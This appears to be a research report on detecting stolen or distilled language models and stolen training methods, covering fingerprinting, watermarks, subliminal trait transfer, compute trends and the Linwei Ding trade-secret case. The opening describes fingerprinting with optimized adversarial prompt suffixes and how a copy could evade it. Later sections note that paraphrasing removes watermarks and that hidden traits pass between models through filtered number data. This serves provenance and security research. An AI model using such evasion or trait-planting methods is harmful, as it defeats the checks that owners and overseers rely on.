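*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a test of whether a model behind an API is derived from another model. The owner of the original model first prepares about 300 prompts. Each ends in a string of tokens that an algorithm has adjusted until the original is slightly more likely to start its answer with one particular word than with another. The difference has to be small because unrelated models would share a large one more often. The owner then sends each prompt to the suspect model about 100 times and records which of the two words appears more often. If the suspect matches the original on far more prompts than unrelated models do, the test classifies it as a derivative.

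Hu and colleagues tested this method, LLMPrint, on five base models, with 463 post-trained variants and 230 quantized ones, which store their weights at lower precision. Using only the text of the answers, it detected 87 to 96 percent of the post-trained variants and 81 to 98 percent of the quantized ones, depending on the base model. The false-positive rate never exceeded 1.5 percent. For post-trained variants of Qwen3-8B, the detection rate was 93.8 percent and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 63.

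Someone who knew the exact prompts could train a copy to evade detection, so the owner would have to keep the prompts secret. Attackers who knew only the general method mostly failed. The unrelated models in the experiment were variants of the other base models, so these error rates may not hold for a rival that has distilled the original.

Similar outputs can also come from similar training data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared 32 models on 250 short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a capital city. For each prompt, it measured the overlap between the models' lists of the 20 most likely next tokens, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Fine-tuned models overlapped with their documented base models by 0.39 on average, and models with no known relationship overlapped by 0.22. But models trained on identical data without any shared weights overlapped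 by 0.48. If a rival obtained a recipe for curating data and used it to rebuild the victim's dataset, its model might therefore resemble the victim's more closely than a fine-tuned copy would.

Wu and colleagues also tested five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The true base was among the two closest candidates for all five models but was the closest for only one. For another, the closest candidate was a model with a different base that had also been trained on R1's outputs. The five models' outputs reflected both their inherited weights and R1. Wu and colleagues recommend using the method to narrow down a list of candidates and warn against treating a score as proof of ancestry.

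The victim also knows the order in which its model saw the training data. Models remember recent examples slightly better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model predicts later examples better than earlier ones. If the victim shuffled its data randomly, an unrelated model should show no such trend, so the test has an exact false-positive rate regardless of what the data contain.

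The test can also work on text alone, without queries to the suspect model. The victim repeats the last part of its model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the original model assigns the suspect text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. A few hundred tokens can be enough. A version without retraining takes less compute but needs several hundred thousand tokens. Both require the victim's full training record, so outsiders cannot run them for a company that keeps its record secret. The experiments used fine-tuned copies, but a faint trend might also appear in distilled models, because they learn from text the victim's model generated.

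The tests differ in how well they survive changes to the copy.

| Test | Further training | Pruning, compression or a new architecture | If the suspect is only available through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention statistics (Yoon and colleagues) | Fine-tuned models still match | Still matches after upcycling; less reliable below 1 billion parameters | Impossible |
| Hidden-unit matching (Zhu and colleagues) | Still matches after 750 billion more tokens | The second version traced layers of the pruned Llama 3.2-3B to its larger parent | Impossible |
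| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Chance of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models | Does not depend on the architecture | Works best if the API reveals token probabilities |
| LLMPrint (Hu and colleagues) | Misses mainly models that have lost much of their ability | Detects most quantized copies | Works with text alone |
| TokenPrint (Wu and colleagues) | Usually narrows the search to the right family | Overlap with the original is 0.92 at 8 bits and 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits | Works if the API lists the likeliest tokens |

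### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also prepare for theft by marking its model, training it to give a secret response to a trigger or to memorise a random string that no other model would have learned. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that such marks make effective tests, but the developer has to alter the model before anyone takes it.

Unusual training data can serve the same purpose without planning. Zhang and Goldstein recount a dispute over Llama3-V, a model that resembled one from the MiniCPM family. Investigators tested whether it could match rare inscriptions from ancient Chinese oracle bones to modern characters. Few developers would have trained a model on that task, so success was hard to attribute to coincidence.

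Watermarks in the text are more fragile. In a common design, the developer's software slightly favours a secret set of words as the model writes, and later checks whether a text contains unusually many of them. Yoon and colleagues point out that paraphrasing the text with another model can remove the pattern. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks inherited from a base model.

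A watermark that the developer's software adds during generation is not part of the weights, so someone who steals only the weights can generate text without it. A distiller who buys text through the API trains its model on watermarked text, and the model may learn to reproduce the watermark. A watermark in a rival's outputs would therefore suggest distillation. Its absence would be weaker evidence against distillation, since a careful distiller could have paraphrased the text before training on it.

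### Traits that travel through unrelated data

A model can pick up more than style and knowledge from another model's outputs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. After discarding every answer that contained anything else, they fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers. The student had started from the same base model as the teacher and had never seen the instruction about cats, but it often named the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

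The strength of the effect depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student chose the cat 3 percent of the time when they updated all its weights, and 87 percent of the time when they froze those weights and trained only the smallest possible add-on, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

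Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA. In one experiment, a student named the wolf 50 percent of the time when the conversation opened with the instruction used in training, but only 13 percent of the time without it, close to an untrained model's 9 percent. Feng and colleagues dispute that LoRA is the cause. They found that Nief's team had not adjusted the learning rate for each size of LoRA add-on, and that more data or other ways of restricting changes to the weights also strengthened the effect.

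Several experiments suggest that traits pass from teacher to student through unrelated data only when the two models share a base, which matters for telling copying from distillation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to a skill. A Qwen model had learned to count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy, and training another copy of the same base model on its answers to unrelated instructions raised that copy's accuracy by 16.8 percentage points. A Nemotron student from Nvidia scored 9.5 percent, practically the same as the control's 9.3 percent.

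Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that sharing a base model helps a student inherit a teacher's traits but is not essential. Using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, they gave the teachers various favourite animals and counted how often a student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
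|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Suppose a victim finds that a rival's model shares one of its own model's odd preferences, and that no text the rival could have bought mentions it. A copy would have the preference from the start. An ordinary distiller's model, trained from its own base model, might also acquire it, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments this happened in only about one in seven to one in three runs, and usually weakly. The shared preference would therefore be perhaps three to seven times as likely under copying as under distillation, assuming the copy kept it through later training. A good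 weight test provides far stronger evidence. The estimate also comes from small models in experiments designed to produce the effect.

Even this modest evidence depends on what the distiller can see. When students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its text, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base. Hidden preferences can also pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose, which Feng and colleagues attribute to faint traces of meaning left after filtering. Numbers or code would therefore be better test material than conversation.

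A rival might also combine theft and distillation by stealing an early version of a model and later training it on text from the model's successor. Because the stolen version and the successor would share a base, the successor's hidden traits should carry over more readily than they would to a model with a different base. A weight test could confirm the theft of the early version, but it would not show how much of the later improvement came from distillation.

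## What stolen methods predict about compute

Weight tests cannot detect stolen methods, so the main evidence is compute use and the timing of capability gains. A developer that steals methods still has to do a full training run, unlike one that steals a finished model, but it gets a better model from that run and from later ones.

### A gain that carries over to later models

Suppose a rival trains its models with C = 10²⁵ FLOP, and its efficiency multiplier m is 1, measured against its own current recipe. It then steals methods that let it reach the same capability with a third of the compute. This multiplies m by a factor s = 3, so the effective compute of its next run is

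E = s × m × C = 3 × 1 × 10²⁵ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the logarithmic rule that Ho and colleagues fitted, capability rises by k × ln(s). With their average slope, k = 0.168, the gain is 0.18 units, about a sixth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips, the run still takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days and costs $10 million to $21 million.

If the rival also doubles its compute, the two factors multiply and E becomes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the gain over the last model before the theft and excludes any progress from the rival's own research.

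| Rival's model | Training compute | Gain without theft | Gain with theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compute as before | 10²⁵ FLOP | 0 | 0.18 |
| Compute doubled | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Compute doubled again | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The theft adds 0.18 units in every row. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, the rival's models move up to a parallel line and stay there, whereas stolen weights would lift only one model off the old line. The advantage lasts until the rival would have found the same methods on its own, which according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could take weeks for some insights and years for others.

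The rival could also use the gain to train an equally good model with less compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rival's capabilities would then not jump, and the only sign of the stolen methods would be a smaller training run.

At a given scale, stolen methods can make the thief at most as efficient as the victim was at the time of the theft. If a rival needs much less compute than the victim's latest recipe does, it must have something else, such as good methods of its own, distillation, hidden chips or stolen weights. The comparison has to use the victim's recent models. If efficiency triples each year, a rival that matches the victim's year-old model with a third of the compute is only as efficient as the victim is now.

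The size of s depends on what the thief gets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements, many worth about 1.2 times the compute, some about 2 times and a very few about 10 times. These would add 0.03, 0.12 and 0.39 units. Outsiders would probably never notice the theft of a single small improvement. One medium improvement and two small ones would bring s close to 3, but only if their effects multiplied in full, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they often don't.

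Even a factor of 3 is hard to measure, because converting a developer's spending into FLOP involves a nearly fivefold uncertainty. But much of that error stays the same from one model to the next if the developer keeps using similar chips at similar prices. Outsiders can therefore estimate a change in m more reliably than its level.

### The wait for a new training run

A stolen pretraining method doesn't improve models that the thief has already trained. The thief has to adapt the method to its own code and chips, complete a new training run and post-train the result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a rough length for the run. If adapting the method takes two months and post-training takes one, a method stolen in January would produce its first finished model in July.

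Meanwhile, the victim keeps improving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold annual gain from algorithms, this multiplies effective compute by 15 in a year and by almost 4 in six months. A thief that gained a factor of 3 from the theft and made no other progress would be further behind after six months than it was before the theft.

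Other methods produce gains sooner. The thief can apply a post-training technique to a model it already has, and a method that reduces the compute needed for inference requires no training. The thief could therefore see a gain within weeks of the theft, but it shouldn't come from better pretraining.

The delay is most useful for clearing a suspect. If the victim knows when the theft happened, any model the rival had finished by then did not benefit from it. A gain some months after the theft is weaker evidence, because lawful imitation also takes months. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies also followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months. Imitation would poorly explain a gain that came before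 the victim had released or announced anything, although the rival might still have discovered the method independently.

A theft would also have to be a single event to cause a visible jump. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as assuming that China had penetrated every leading American AI company and was downloading their research nightly. If that were true, a Chinese developer's m would follow the American companies' at a roughly constant distance, with no jump. A competent developer that relied on published papers could produce the same curve.

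### A smaller bill for experiments

Developers use most of their R&D compute to find out what works. A thief that already knows can skip many of the failed trials. One such discovery was the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, which developers got wrong until the Chinchilla study in 2022. Finding the mistake took a series of massive training runs, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but someone could pass on the result in a sentence.

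A developer that spends 10 units on R&D compute might put 1 into the final run and 9 into experiments, which is close to OpenAI's split in 2024. If stolen methods let it do half as many experiments and it keeps the final run the same size, its total spending falls to 5.5 units and the final run's share rises from 10 to 18 percent. If it puts the savings into the final run instead, that run grows to 5.5 units, or 55 percent of the budget. By the logarithmic rule, the larger run adds 0.29 units of capability, so the saving on experiments could be worth more than a threefold gain in training efficiency.

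Denain and Wu looked for a lawful version of this effect. They reasoned that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so these companies should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final runs. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

| Company | Final runs as a share of R&D compute spending | Other R&D compute spending per dollar of final run |
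|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| MiniMax, without final runs for its video models | 12.2% | $7.20 |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai spends nearly as much on experiments, relative to its final runs, as OpenAI does. The bottom row is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed the video models from the final runs but could not remove the related experiments from the total. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. If MiniMax started at 12.2 percent and then halved its experiments, its share would rise to about 22 percent, still inside that interval, so the data are too rough to reveal even a very successful theft.

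More precise data would still not separate theft from reading. Denain and Wu list several ways in which a follower can save experiments:

- learning from publications and rumours;
- working out from a competitor's model how the competitor built it;
- training on the competitor's outputs;
- concentrating on an approach because someone else has shown it to be possible.

The paper notes that MiniMax's high share is consistent with Anthropic's report that the company had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would be distillation. Distillation and the other explanations all shift the compute budget in the same direction as stolen methods, so the shift is probably about as likely under any of them as under theft.

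A thief might also use as much compute for experiments as before, to improve on the stolen methods. The figures for experiments include generating synthetic training data, and the stolen methods might require more of it. So if a company's experiment compute doesn't fall, that is only weak evidence against theft. A final-run share near 55 percent would be more striking, but outsiders could see it only if the company published its accounts.

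### Methods that work better at larger scale

So far s has been constant, but some methods help more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on their work and names the Chinchilla correction as a second case. The correction mattered little until training runs became very large, which may be one reason nobody made it earlier.

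Suppose a stolen method has s = 3 at 10²⁵ FLOP, and s doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so that it is 1.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 6 at 10²⁶. On the chart, the rival's models move to a steeper line, where ten times as much compute adds 0.50 units instead of 0.39. If the rival doubles its compute to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the theft, it gains 0.34 units in all, compared with 0.30 if s had stayed at 3.

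A thief with a small cluster might even test such a method, see hardly any benefit and drop it.

One stolen method can also look like years of good research if its advantage grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical developer that switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of its models. If the transformer's advantage were ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the developer's algorithms would seem to have become ten times better. Similarly, a rival that stole one such method and then bought more chips would show rising efficiency long after the theft.

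### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The derivation also assumes that the thief can make the stolen methods work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights that range from a tuning trick that can be described in a few sentences to a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Some exist only in a few researchers' minds. A thief with the documents but without those people has to work out the missing parts through experiments. That lowers s, lengthens the delay and reduces the saving on experiments.

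Aschenbrenner thinks many key secrets would fit into a short conversation. Several people had told him that an hour's talk could give a competitor enough to wipe out a quantitative trading firm's advantage. He was describing ideas that an expert could use straight away. That may be true of a trading rule or a scaling law, but probably not of a large training pipeline.

A rival can gain some of a secret's value without stealing it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company has shown that something is possible, others know that the effort will pay off. The effect of theft is only what it adds to such imitation. If watching the victim's products would have let the rival double its efficiency, and the stolen methods triple it instead, the theft accounts for a factor of 1.5, or 0.07 units.

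Hiring a competitor's researchers is a lawful way to obtain its know-how, including the parts nobody wrote down. Comparing the hiring developer's m before they arrive and after they have trained a model, using the same reference recipe both times, could show roughly how large s can be. Meta would be a good test, because it recruited many researchers from its rivals in 2025 and already had a great deal of compute. As of April 2026, Epoch AI thought the results remained to be seen. A large gain at Meta would probably overstate what a thief could get from files, since the new researchers also brought their general ability and could keep producing new ideas.

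Hiring doesn't necessarily help the companies that are behind. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller Mistral AI, but others have gone from universities with little compute to companies with a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

### Secrets compared with a larger cluster

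In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He estimated that better methods were raising compute efficiency by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. The leading American companies had stopped publishing their advances, so he expected their lead in methods to grow to years if they could keep those advances secret. At the rate he estimated, a two-year lead is worth 10 times the compute and a four-year lead 100 times. He also expected developers to run out of training text, after which more compute would no longer produce better models with the old methods. A technique that solved this problem would be worth more than any cluster, and a single factor s could not describe its effect.

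Epoch AI is sceptical that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI points out that a new training run takes months and that both Chinese companies still spend large sums on experiments. It also argues that the leader can copy the follower too, and that if both adopt a new technique, the gap remains tenfold.

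This last argument is weaker for theft than for published work or staff moves, because the victim already has the method and only the thief gains from the transfer.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the victim has 10 times as much training compute as the rival and its methods are 10 times as efficient, which gives it 100 times the effective compute. If the rival steals all the methods, the victim's lead shrinks to 10 times. The theft helps the rival as much as a cluster 10 times as large would, in line with Aschenbrenner's claim, but still leaves it behind by a factor of 10, as Epoch AI would expect.

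Running fewer experiments might let a rival close much of the remaining gap, at least for one model. Suppose the victim uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 10 for the final run. A rival with a tenth of that budget would normally use 1 unit for its own final run. If it could halve its experiments and put all the saved compute into the run, it would use 5.5 units, and the gap in training compute would fall from a factor of 10 to 1.8. This is compatible with Epoch AI's argument, but the spending of Z.ai and MiniMax suggests that lawful copying has not made such a split possible. It is unknown whether theft could.

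Another disagreement is about how much there is to steal. Even if inferior methods accounted for the entire half-year by which Lohn thinks Chinese models trail, closing that lag would be worth only a factor of 1.8 in compute at Aschenbrenner's rate. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's view, because he expected American companies to leak their secrets and named this as the most likely way for China to stay competitive. The lag could be short because the secrets are leaking or because there are few important ones.

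*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is closer to the second view. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018. The post attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to adjustments for particular hardware. Its author says they are not an expert and wrote it quickly. If the estimate is right, a thief who wanted a tenfold gain in efficiency would have to look mainly for data recipes or a new kind of training.

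### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the supercomputers that Google uses to train and run large models. The secrets included details of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's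 AI secrets case*.

The trade secrets in the case concerned infrastructure, so they would have affected C rather than m in the formula E = m × C. Better infrastructure raises C by letting a developer build larger clusters or get more operations out of each chip. If a developer's chips ran at 20 percent of their peak speed and stolen software raised that to 40 percent, the same chips would perform twice as many operations. But an outsider who counted the chips and still assumed 20 percent would conclude that m had doubled. Stolen infrastructure know-how can therefore look the same to an outsider as stolen training methods.

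Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecution experts said Ding could have used the documents to "skip huge parts of the design process" of a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to build. The defence replied that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, and that more than 160,000 Google employees had access to many of them. Ding had founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

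The jury had also found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage, but the judge overturned those convictions in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). His seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand. In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

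Ding's theft has had no known effect on any model's capability. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises a defence memorandum that cites the judge's earlier finding that Ding had built no product with the documents and seemed unable to get his company going. Even valuable methods don't show up in a rival's compute use or capability unless the rival does a training run.

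A few months after Ding's arrest in 2024, Aschenbrenner called the case probably just the tip of the iceberg. The judge later described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Clumsy thieves are more likely to get caught, so the cases that reach court may make stolen methods look less useful than they can be. The same documents could have been worth far more to a company that already had a large cluster and the engineers to run it.

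## Whether independent progress is gradual

A sudden gain in capability suggests theft only if developers rarely make such gains on their own. Independent progress is roughly steady for the whole industry over several years, but much less reliably so for a single developer over a few months, which is the case an investigator usually has to judge.

### Why small improvements average out

A developer's progress will look steady if it comes from many small improvements, even if each one arrives at random. Six of the small, 1.2-fold improvements that Amodei describes triple a developer's efficiency (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). If a developer finds six a year on average, then in about seven years out of ten it will find between four and eight, multiplying its efficiency by 2 to 4.3 that year.

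One of his rare tenfold improvements equals about 13 small ones. A developer that found only tenfold improvements would need one every two years to keep the same average pace, but its progress would come in sudden leaps between long flat stretches.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that independent progress is gradual. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains reduced it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. The two gains hardly depended on each other, so a developer could benefit from a better dataset without waiting for a matching change in its models.

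Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the compute in a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Patel and Han also argue that model research mattered mainly because it let developers use more compute, for example by keeping long runs stable. A developer that solves a problem like instability might suddenly be able to train a much bigger model.

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose almost linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though their method uses no release dates. But the frontier is whichever model is best at the time, so it can hide a pause by one developer if another makes a large advance.

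### Measured rates of progress

Estimates of how much efficiency improves each year range from 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Ho and co-authors of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold and an estimate of about 3-fold by Gundlach and co-authors, based on the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025 gives about 6-fold.

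The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. For each level, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold.

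| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in a year | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining compute for a given capability, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given score on many benchmarks | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| MIRI, median | Lowest training compute to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 4 times |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 times | 7.7 times |

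Catch-up figures can overstate progress because the first model to reach a level may have used more compute than it needed. Suppose it used 10²⁵ FLOP when the best recipe of the day would have needed 2 × 10²⁴, and a year later another developer reaches the same level with 5 × 10²³. The fitted line shows a 20-fold gain, but methods improved only fourfold. The figures also include gains from distillation and would include gains from stolen methods, so an investigator who treats them as the pace of honest research may be using a baseline that already includes the effects of theft. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was a 20-fold gain, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

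Whether a rival's efficiency looks suspicious can depend on the baseline. A rival that matches a year-old frontier model with a tenth of the compute is three times as efficient as expected under the 2024 figure, but unremarkable under either of MIRI's figures.

Even a developer with complete records can get more than one figure for how much its methods improved. In an invented example from Davidson, a company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 3.3 times. If it instead tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5 times.

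### One large innovation

The clearest break in the trend came with reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that progress on its Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale, sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Its growth also sped up, by 40 percent in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes a larger change, from doubling every 7 months to doubling every 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on.

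Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend curves by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. For the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Capabilities jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then improved two to three times as fast.

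A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not been training models for that setup, though the measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. A rival that leaps ahead only in those subjects may simply have improved its reinforcement learning. An equal leap on tasks that are hard to check would fit that explanation less well.

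The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was also large. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, which OpenAI released seven months later, scores 2.28. At their average slope, that gain would take 21 times the compute (exp(0.51 / 0.168)), or 13 to 70 times across the range of slopes they found. Because o1 took little additional training compute, an outsider would have seen OpenAI's efficiency multiplier rise roughly 20-fold in seven months, though part of that rise came from longer thinking.

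Individual developers' trends are more uneven than the industry's. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration at the time, but their pace of progress roughly doubled in late 2025.

Together, these two developers have about eight years on the index and two breaks, or one break every four years. If theft always doubled a thief's pace, a doubling in a given year would be only about four times as likely with theft as without it. Two breaks are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and leading developers may have more breaks than others, but a doubled pace still seems too common to be strong evidence of theft.

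### Progress that arrives all at once

A developer's internal records can contain an even sharper break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

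Cotra and Denain (2026), working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the model's typical probability for the true next token rose by 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

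The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks most of the break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power that earlier training runs couldn't exploit. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the leading explanation.

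OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the sample of code is small, though he doubts that these explain the curve's shape. He reads the chart as showing little change in pretraining over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, followed by a huge improvement. If he is right, OpenAI's progress plateaued and then jumped without any theft.

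According to Techkoll, METR found no matching jump in benchmark performance, as measured by either the Epoch index or its own capability index. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss still rises 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent).

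When a rival publishes its base models, investigators can measure the loss themselves and check whether a sudden gain in capability came with a fall in loss. If it did not, a stolen pretraining method is a poor explanation for the gain, but a stolen reinforcement learning technique could still explain it. The comparison works best within one family of models, because different tokenizers give different losses.

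Infrequent releases can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a developer's efficiency improves sixfold a year and it releases a model every three months, each model will show a gain of about 1.6 times. If it releases nothing for 18 months, the next model will show a gain of about 15 times. One of Epoch AI's checks handles this by interpolating between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. For a single rival, the simplest correction is to convert the gain to an annual rate, using the time since its previous model.

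Even then, a handful of models may not be enough to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope. METR drew Anthropic's recent acceleration as a change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the same data also fit quite well with a jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

### Scores that turn slopes into steps

The way a benchmark is scored can make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose each task has 20 steps, and a model passes a task only if it gets every step right. Suppose also that the model's error rate per step halves every six months and that its errors are independent.

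| Month | Steps the model gets right | Tasks it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 6 | 90% | 12% |
| 12 | 95% | 36% |
| 18 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 24 | 98.75% | 78% |

If the developer released models only at months 0 and 18, the public would see a model that almost always failed and then one that usually succeeded. An investigator who knows that the task has 20 steps can recover the success rate per step by taking the twentieth root of the pass rate, since 0.60^(1/20) ≈ 0.975.

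The mix of tasks matters as well. Ho and colleagues model the score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C here stands for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for how closely the tasks resemble each other in difficulty. Take a model one year of frontier progress (0.55 units) below the benchmark's difficulty. With varied tasks (α = 2) it scores 25 percent, and a year later 50 percent. With very uniform tasks (α = 8) the same year takes it from 1 percent to 50.

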